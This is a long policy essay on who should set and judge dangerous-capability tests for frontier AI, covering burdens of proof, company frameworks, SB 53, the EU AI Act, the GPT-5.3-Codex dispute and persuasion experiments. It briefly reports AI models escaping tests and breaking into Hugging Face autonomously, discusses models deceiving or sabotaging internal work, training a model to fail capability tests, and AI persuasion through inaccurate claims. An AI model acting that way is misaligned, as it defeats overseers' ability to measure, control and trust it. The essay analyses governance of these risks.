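Because biology tests are only proxies, a rule that a score of 70% is dangerous and 69% isn't would often be wrong, and it would ignore everything else the testers had learned. Developers therefore want the people who have seen the most evidence to weigh all of it. OpenAI's leaders kept part of this view even when they proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, accepts that interpreting shared standards would still take some judgement.

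Anthropic's experience is probably the best evidence for this argument. In May 2025 it turned on stricter safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It then put considerable effort, including a randomised controlled trial, into finding out whether the risk was high. More than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that it was, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of its policy. Anthropic said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can't show that a model is safe or convince others that it is dangerous.

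But uncertainty doesn't automatically favour release. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60. A precise test has a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points, and a crude one has a typical error of 20. If the errors follow a bell curve and the testers have no other evidence, the chance that a model is really over the threshold is:

| Best estimate of the model's ability | With the precise test | With the crude test |
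|---|---|---|
| 50, below the threshold | 2% | 31% |
| 70, above the threshold | 98% | 69% |

A company that adds safeguards whenever the chance of a dangerous capability exceeds 10% would add them to the stronger model regardless of the test's precision, but to the weaker model only if the test was crude. A company that waits until it is 95% sure would never add them to the weaker model, and would add them to the stronger one only if the test was precise. A crude test therefore makes the first company more cautious and the second less cautious.

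So the effect of immature science depends on the burden of proof. An outsider could set that burden in advance, for instance by requiring safeguards unless the company shows that the chance is below 10%. The company would still estimate the chance. Companies sometimes accept such a burden voluntarily, as Anthropic did in 2025. The argument for relying on companies' judgement doesn't show that they should also be free to choose the burden of proof.

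Developers can argue that caution becomes too burdensome if testers can almost never rule a capability out. Almost every new model would then count as dangerous, so the verdict wouldn't help separate riskier models from safer ones. Karnofsky also thinks that if Anthropic paused on its own while the evidence was still unclear, people would see it as a false alarm and take later warnings less seriously. That is a reasonable argument against a pause, but it is weaker against less disruptive precautions, such as the 2025 safeguards, which Anthropic kept in place while it continued to sell its models.

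### Keeping the tests secret

A good biology test is somewhat dangerous. Testers find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon by asking about the steps where beginners fail, so the complete set of questions is also a guide to what a beginner has to get right. A published answer key would be more dangerous, and a very detailed threshold could also help by revealing which problems the experts consider decisive.

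Another reason to keep test questions private is that publishing them can make the results unreliable. Questions that appear online may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by recognising them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warned about this in November 2026, in a paper on safety evaluations generally, and recommended new and varied test questions. On a dangerous-capability test, this contamination would make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer could also exploit a known test by training its model to fail the questions while leaving the underlying ability mostly intact.

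A company can show hazardous material to a few reviewers with security clearance, as governments already do with weapons research, so the hazard isn't a reason to keep the material from everyone. OpenAI proposes much of what such a review would need, including classified computing for CAISI and help from national security specialists. Anthropic has accepted a narrow version of this review. If it heavily redacts a Risk Report on a "highly capable" model, a third party will check whether the redactions change the conclusions. Williams and Freund point out that the threshold for this check is very high, since a model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

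Companies could safely disclose much of what critics want to know. A company could say that it ran twelve tests, dropped two, spent three weeks on elicitation, and treats any three high scores as an alarm, without helping anyone grow a pathogen. It could also give a reviewer its full test plan before testing. The reviewer could later confirm that the company had followed the plan, which would provide most of the benefit of preregistration without publishing any questions.

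Karnofsky has a more practical objection to outside review. A reviewer who has seen private material can criticise the company with great authority, and the company can't fully answer without revealing the material, which leaves it exposed if the reviewer is unreasonable. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Government staff would have fewer such ties, but Karnofsky doubts that agencies want to give public opinions on individual companies. He still wants regular outside review as soon as possible, but he worries about promising it before a suitable reviewer exists.

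### How a rigid threshold can distort safety work

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original if-then proposal in 2023, and he began pushing for a new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025. He thinks the old version partly succeeded. Its biological threshold required Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. That took work from many teams with other priorities, who had to build filters into the company's products, handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers should get exemptions. Karnofsky believes these teams cooperated because the goal was public and had the leadership's backing, and that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without such a goal.

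The next set of thresholds was different because nobody knew how to meet the requirements. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that much security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

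Karnofsky says this had two bad effects. First, the requirements were so far out of reach that they stopped guiding anyone's work. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that models wouldn't reach the threshold soon. Second, he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. Declaring a model over the threshold could have damaged Anthropic severely, with little benefit to the public if its competitors carried on. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want its staff to keep working under that pressure.

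He also worries that rigid requirements misdirect effort. Anthropic concentrated on stopping thieves from copying its models, and may have neglected more mundane improvements to its general security. When staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

The rewrite moved the hardest requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky expects the new Risk Reports to be more honest, because the people writing them can describe a risk as high without automatically triggering a penalty they consider senseless. Williams and Freund reached a similar view. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it in name only by using an escape clause. Relying on the clause would have given the company a reason to play down the risk it was adding, so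 they preferred that it drop the promise openly. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework".

Karnofsky's account also supports the critics, more than he may have intended. He is a senior insider, and he describes staff who felt pressure to reach one verdict because of the consequences of the other. The German banks had the same kind of incentive when their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Anthropic relieved the pressure by reducing the consequences of a bad verdict, but it could also have given the decision to someone who wouldn't be affected by them. Its solution probably does produce more honest reports, but a finding of high risk no longer stops anything by itself. An outside regulator wouldn't have to apply thresholds rigidly either. It could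 have the power to grant extensions or accept alternative safeguards, and the company would then have to persuade the regulator and not just itself.

If the safeguards were unachievable, a company would still have a strong reason to hold back awkward results from an outside judge. If the judge had power over only one company, a strict verdict would mostly benefit its rivals. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave these risks up to the companies. With enough political support, he would want governments to enforce a system inspired by drug regulation, in which developers have to make the case that the risks are low. He defends company discretion mainly as the best option while that support is missing.

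### The outside rules that company leaders want

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. Anthropic proposed a law along these lines, which according to Quartz (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

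OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Its chief global affairs officer conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that the announcement followed several incidents in which AI models had broken out of tests, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies may want to reassure investors, but they also have a reason to want rules that bind their competitors, because a company loses much less of its lead by adopting a safeguard if everyone else has to adopt it too.

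At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. His outline includes government authority to block unsafe models and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

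OpenAI's proposal would leave more of the decisions with developers. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency has enough staff and expertise. Lehane's September article still relied on that blueprint. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

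The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that under this plan the evaluation is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. An agency that can't keep up with releases wouldn't delay any of them. OpenAI argues that useful products shouldn't wait for an understaffed agency, and that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Ball also supported the plan, because testing by a civilian agency, mostly in the open, is less likely to turn into a licensing system. These are good reasons to have a deadline and more than one evaluator, but they leave open who should stop a release if CAISI finds a model too dangerous and the developer disagrees. Lehane answers that OpenAI will slow or stop when the risk is unacceptable, which leaves that judgement with OpenAI.

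Under Amodei's plan, companies would give up the final say over release but would still run their own tests and write their own risk assessments, which outsiders would audit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to cheat. He can't see how a law could require a risk report that would be hard for such a company to game. Amodei also leaves Anthropic the very large decision of whether to stop. He writes that it would do so if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would notice this.

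## The case for keeping company judgement under outside rules

A company prepares its own accounts because nobody else knows what it bought and sold, but it doesn't write the accounting rules. In the United States, the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes them, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and an outside auditor checks the accounts. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points to this arrangement as a model for AI. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

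Under this middle position, companies would go on testing their own models, since they have the access and the experience, but outsiders would set or check some of the choices. That could change very little or a great deal, depending on the choices. Four tools come up most often:

| Tool | What it constrains | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set by a public authority | How much danger is too much | Which tests to run and what the results mean |
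| Tests and decision rules registered in advance | Changes made after seeing the scores | Which tests and rules to register |
| Reporting standard | What the company can leave out of its system card | The tests, the threshold and the verdict |
| Independent audit | Whether the company followed its rules, or whether its verdict was sound | Whatever the auditor has no power to overrule |

### Thresholds from a public authority

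A public authority could set a threshold in terms of computing power, ability or risk. Computing power is easy to check but is a poor indicator of danger. An official threshold for ability would probably have to use words like "meaningful help", so companies would have nearly as much room to interpret it as they have now. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be, as in nuclear power and aviation.

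Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people. The company has to turn this limit into something it can test. If it thinks 20 groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 0.005 percentage points, or one extra success in 20,000 attempts. If it thinks only two groups would try, the model may raise each group's chance by ten times as much.

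No laboratory study could measure such a small difference, and nobody knows how many groups would try. A company could therefore accept a strict official limit and still get the answer it wanted by assuming a low number of attackers. The regulator would have to set that number too, or at least approve it.

An official threshold would still prevent a company from raising the limit as its own model approached it, and all companies would face the same limit. The public, through its government, would also decide how much risk to accept.

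### Registering the tests before running them

If a company gave a reviewer its test plan in advance, the plan would have to list the tests and specify the tools and number of attempts the model gets, the time set aside for elicitation, the score that counts as high on each test, and the number of high scores that raises the alarm. If a test turned out to be broken, the company could fix it but would have to record the change and report the results from before and after the fix.

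OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. OpenAI also added several new practice networks to another test and repaired an old one. These are ordinary reasons, but without a registered plan, readers can't tell whether OpenAI made each decision before or after it saw the scores.

When the company registers its plan matters, because companies test models repeatedly during training. If staff already know that a half-trained model scores 50%, they can register a threshold of 70% and be fairly confident that the finished model will score below it. So the company would have to register its plan before the first test of any version, or keep the same plan from one model to the next.

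Registering a bad test plan also doesn't improve it. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three of its main cyber tests was necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to count as High, so one low score keeps a model below that threshold. Registering the rule would prevent OpenAI from loosening it later, but somebody else would have to ask for a stricter one.

### Reports and audits

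A reporting standard could require every company to list the tests it dropped, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities and explain how it combined the scores. Outsiders could then compare companies and notice omissions. Each company would still choose its tests and decide what the results mean, though it might choose more carefully if it expected critics to read the details.

Audits can go further, but an audit can be either of two different jobs. One auditor might check whether the company did what its framework required. Another might look at the same evidence and judge whether the model had crossed the threshold. The first could find that a company fully complied with a useless framework, and Gallagher argues that auditing won't fix much if the standards are "hollow".

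One option is regulatory markets, an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would define the outcomes it wanted, then license and oversee private bodies that competed to develop technical methods for achieving them. These bodies could probably update a test much faster than a legislature could. But if companies can choose their own regulator, the bodies may compete by being lenient, so the arrangement depends on the government being willing to take licences away.

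According to Gallagher, former White House adviser Dean Ball has defended the lack of detailed standards in California's law, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the standards, but she doesn't want the regulated companies to write them either.

### What experts said about who should decide

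In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts who should set thresholds for advanced AI systems and who should check them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, published the results in a white paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The researchers invited 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside that network. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, and about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies.

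The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for the statements closest to the dispute:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
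| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| State actors should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 0.89 |
| Companies should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 0.79 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
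| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants rejected the last statement more firmly than any other in the survey. They objected much less to companies checking their own models, perhaps because agreeing didn't rule out a second check by someone else. So they favoured something like the middle position, in which companies take part but don't write the thresholds alone.

The survey also gives developers some support. On average, participants were exactly neutral about a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. They also agreed (1.21) that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate. Private-sector participants agreed with this less than everyone else (0.67 against 1.46), which is a little surprising because immature science is one of developers' main arguments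 for discretion. Private-sector participants were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

The high score for conflicts of interest shows less than it seems to, because almost anyone can agree that such conflicts "can" influence thresholds. The statement doesn't address how often they do or by how much. Schuett and colleagues also note that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have suggested that they were. The survey is good evidence of what people who advise governments on AI wanted in 2024, but it can't show that their preferred system would catch more dangerous models.

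### California and New York enforce the company's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, it covers developers that have trained, or are training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

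SB 53 requires these companies to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't say how capable a model has to be before it poses that risk. Each company has to describe how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds. It also picks the tests and judges the results. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any.

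A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

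New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes the same basic duty to publish a framework and follow it. Gallagher points out that it also leaves the substance to the companies. She says this is because legislators could pass something only by building on what the industry was already doing. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

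Under an early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, the attorney general would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a legal defence if someone sued over harm caused by its model. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, with the legal defence as the reason to join. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but it wouldn't choose tests or set capability thresholds.

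The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it keeps the legal right to choose its tests, set its thresholds and judge the results itself.

### The European Union can overrule a company

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers have to evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explains in detail how they can do so. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

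Signatories have less freedom than companies in California to decide which dangers count, because the code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This is presumably why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

Under the code, the company still defines its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it has to justify both decisions to the EU's AI Office and leave a safety margin. It also chooses its tests, subject to standards for rigour and elicitation. It has to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or the company looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

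Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model, run its own evaluation, and appoint experts to help. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Who picks the tests | Who sets the capability threshold | Who judges |
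|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Company | Company | Company |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Company, usually with outside evaluators as well | Company, which must justify it | Company first, but the Commission can run its own evaluation and act on it |

The EU comes closest to the middle position, at least on paper. The company makes the first judgement, and a public authority has the power to disagree. The authority may not have enough skilled people to use that power.

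### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in California shows how much can depend on the wording of a company's framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out.

For a model at that level, the OpenAI Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to protect the company if the model deceives people or sabotages work while many employees are using it.

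The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the watchdog had misread the framework. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability.

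The phrase OpenAI used was already in the framework's table, in the same row as the safeguards but in the column that describes the risks. A model that can't act independently for long is much less able to escape or sabotage a company's research, so it would make some sense for the safeguards to depend on autonomy too.

But other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's position. The requirement itself has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI also listed a lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims it could make in a Safeguards Report to show that it had dealt with misalignment. On that reading, OpenAI could use low autonomy to meet the requirement, but not to skip it. It would have had to make the argument in the report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to assess it.

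Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Their reading is probably the better one, but a court might not have to agree.

OpenAI was monitoring employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. It also believed the monitoring indicated a low tendency towards misalignment.

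### Two burdens of proof for one model

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, judged that the model lacked this autonomy.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on practice networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside company.

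OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it accepted that the model lacked the ability because the model hadn't demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity burden of proof to autonomy, it would probably have had to add the safeguards even under its own reading. The framework left OpenAI free to choose the burden of proof, and SB 53 doesn't set one either.

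### How the dispute ended

California's attorney general is the official who could have taken OpenAI to court. In February the office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law, but it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There was no public sign of an enforcement action by early December 2026, so nobody with legal authority has publicly decided what the clause means.

The Midas Project raised the matter again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). The break-in weakens OpenAI's defence for the models involved, which reportedly operated on their own for days, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability. OpenAI promised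 a technical report but didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the newer models had reached the Critical level.

By then, the legal background had also changed. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which doesn't contain the disputed clause and which OpenAI now designates as its framework under the California law. In February, Nolan had described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under California law, but in July she called that document voluntary.

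### What a law can do with a company's own promises

SB 53 improves on a purely voluntary policy. It allows penalties when a company breaks a promise, requires the company to explain material changes to its framework publicly, and gives outsiders a text to compare with the company's behaviour. Without that text, the Midas Project would have had no clause to cite.

But the law can't enforce a promise that the company never made or has taken back. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have deleted the disputed clause, then published its reasons within 30 days. The model and the safeguards would have been the same, and the Midas Project would have had no case under that clause. Johnston called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed.

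A prosecutor would have a harder time enforcing the newer framework. It copies the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, as "Tier 3", but Tier 3 doesn't carry the earlier promise to halt development. Instead, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" measures and won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, which it determines itself. It says it "may" ask outside experts for help.

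Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which Gallagher considers much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic then loosened in February. One innocent reason to separate the two is that a company may want to try ambitious safety practices without risking a fine whenever one fails. But the separation can also leave the promises outsiders most want to enforce in the document the law doesn't cover.

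Penalties can also make companies write vaguer promises, because it is easier to show that a company broke a precise one. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later with a score of 71.9% and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. Anyone could see the problem because the rule contained a number. Critics would have had a much weaker case if xAI had promised only that its models would be "acceptably honest".

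Google's framework has a less precise rule, which requires a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. Google hadn't put a number on "material", so it could largely decide for itself whether its rule required more testing.

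Legislators could require unclear wording in a safety framework to be interpreted against the company that wrote it, as courts often interpret unclear insurance policies against the insurer. OpenAI would then have gained little by calling its clause ambiguous. Companies might respond by promising less, so the law would also have to specify minimum content, such as the abilities every company must test for and the burden of proof for ruling them out. Someone other than the companies would have to write those minimums and keep them up to date.

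## Which tests are run

A law listing the abilities that companies must at least test for would matter most for dangers that some companies test for and others don't. Persuasion is the clearest example. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, when the company rewrote its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the list. Once a company drops a danger from its list, it no longer has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for that danger, so choosing what to test for can matter more than any later decision.

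### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

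OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that, in place of the tests, the company would rely on its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports objections to the change from several critics. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were getting more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might stop prioritising a risk just as their models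 got closer to posing it.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with weapons or cyberattacks. His point is reasonable, since the harm depends on who uses the model, on whom, and how often, which OpenAI can observe only after release. But rules for customers don't constrain OpenAI itself, which decides what positions its models will argue for.

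In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the criterion OpenAI had in mind could only be the last of the five, which requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. He thinks the criterion makes sense, because there is less need to prepare for a harm that society can fix once it starts, but he objects that persuasion could prevent the fix, since people who have been persuaded may not want one.

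### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides much better evidence. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each person chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

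The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, the AI models moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did. The debaters moved people 6 points less than the models did. The gap was still 4 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and reviewed what it would have said in their place. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people almost 6 points less than the models did.

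The models' main advantage was probably the amount of information they provided. They wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader had been inaccurate.

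In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI model raised it by 21p.

These are large effects for a conversation of about ten minutes, but they didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

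The results support some of OpenAI's five criteria better than others:

| Criterion | Evidence from the experiments | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible path from the capability to severe harm | Models changed people's opinions and small donations, which are several steps away from severe harm | Unclear |
| Measurable with tests that closely track the potential harm | Researchers can measure persuasion well, but did so with paid survey participants | Partly |
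| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No result comes near this | Not shown |
| Net new: nobody could do the same with older tools, at the same scale and cost | Models beat experts, and can talk to far more people at once | Probably |
| Immediate or beyond remedy | Most of the effect faded within five to ten months | Mostly not |

The last row depends on timing. If a campaign used these models in the week before an election, the effect might not fade until after people had voted, and the election result would stand. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test votes, and they point out that it is hard to get people into a long text conversation without paying them.

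On this evidence, OpenAI can defend leaving persuasion out of its Tracked Categories, but leaving it out of its Research Categories too is harder to defend. OpenAI created the Research Categories for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and persuasion seems to fit that description at least as well as some of the abilities included. OpenAI gave no separate reason for the omission. It brought manipulation back in its 2026 legal framework, but without levels that a test result could trigger.

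Outsiders studied persuasion despite the gap in OpenAI's testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the experiments, and the researchers could use models already on the market. Biology tests are much harder for outsiders to run because the public versions of the models refuse many of the questions. But researchers who study a released model can't warn anyone before its release.

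### Nuclear weapons and autonomy

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to its research list, citing the need for classified information and the physical barriers to making a weapon, which requires fissile material and specialised equipment that a model can't supply. OpenAI still builds its models to refuse dangerous requests in this area and tests whether they do, but those tests don't show what a model could do if it didn't refuse.

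Even Mowshowitz accepted this change, because he considers biological weapons by far the larger threat. The reasons for it apply better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't need fissile material. OpenAI responds that nuclear risks are probably much more severe, so it will research those first.

OpenAI also split the old framework's Model Autonomy category into three, a less noticed change that may have mattered more. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but created Research Categories for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources without human help). OpenAI said the threat models for these two weren't mature enough. Mowshowitz objected at the time that autonomy was emerging quickly and belonged at the top level.

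Ten months later, OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust test for it. Tracking the ability would have committed OpenAI to measuring it at every covered release, though it wouldn't have guaranteed a good test. This is stronger evidence than the persuasion case that a company's choice of categories can leave it without a test it needs. It also shows how the science of testing an ability can stay immature if a company gives the ability less attention because the tests are poor.

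### Which models get tested

After choosing the dangers, a company decides which models to test for them. Under OpenAI's framework, no outsider has a say in this.

The framework's exemption covers models that OpenAI derives from one below High, for example by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples), or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run). The exemption doesn't apply if there is reason to believe that the derived model's capability has increased significantly.

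This makes sense for most distilled and quantized models, because they usually can't do more than the original. Fine-tuning is different because its purpose is often to make a model better at something. In 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the framework updated, but he complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

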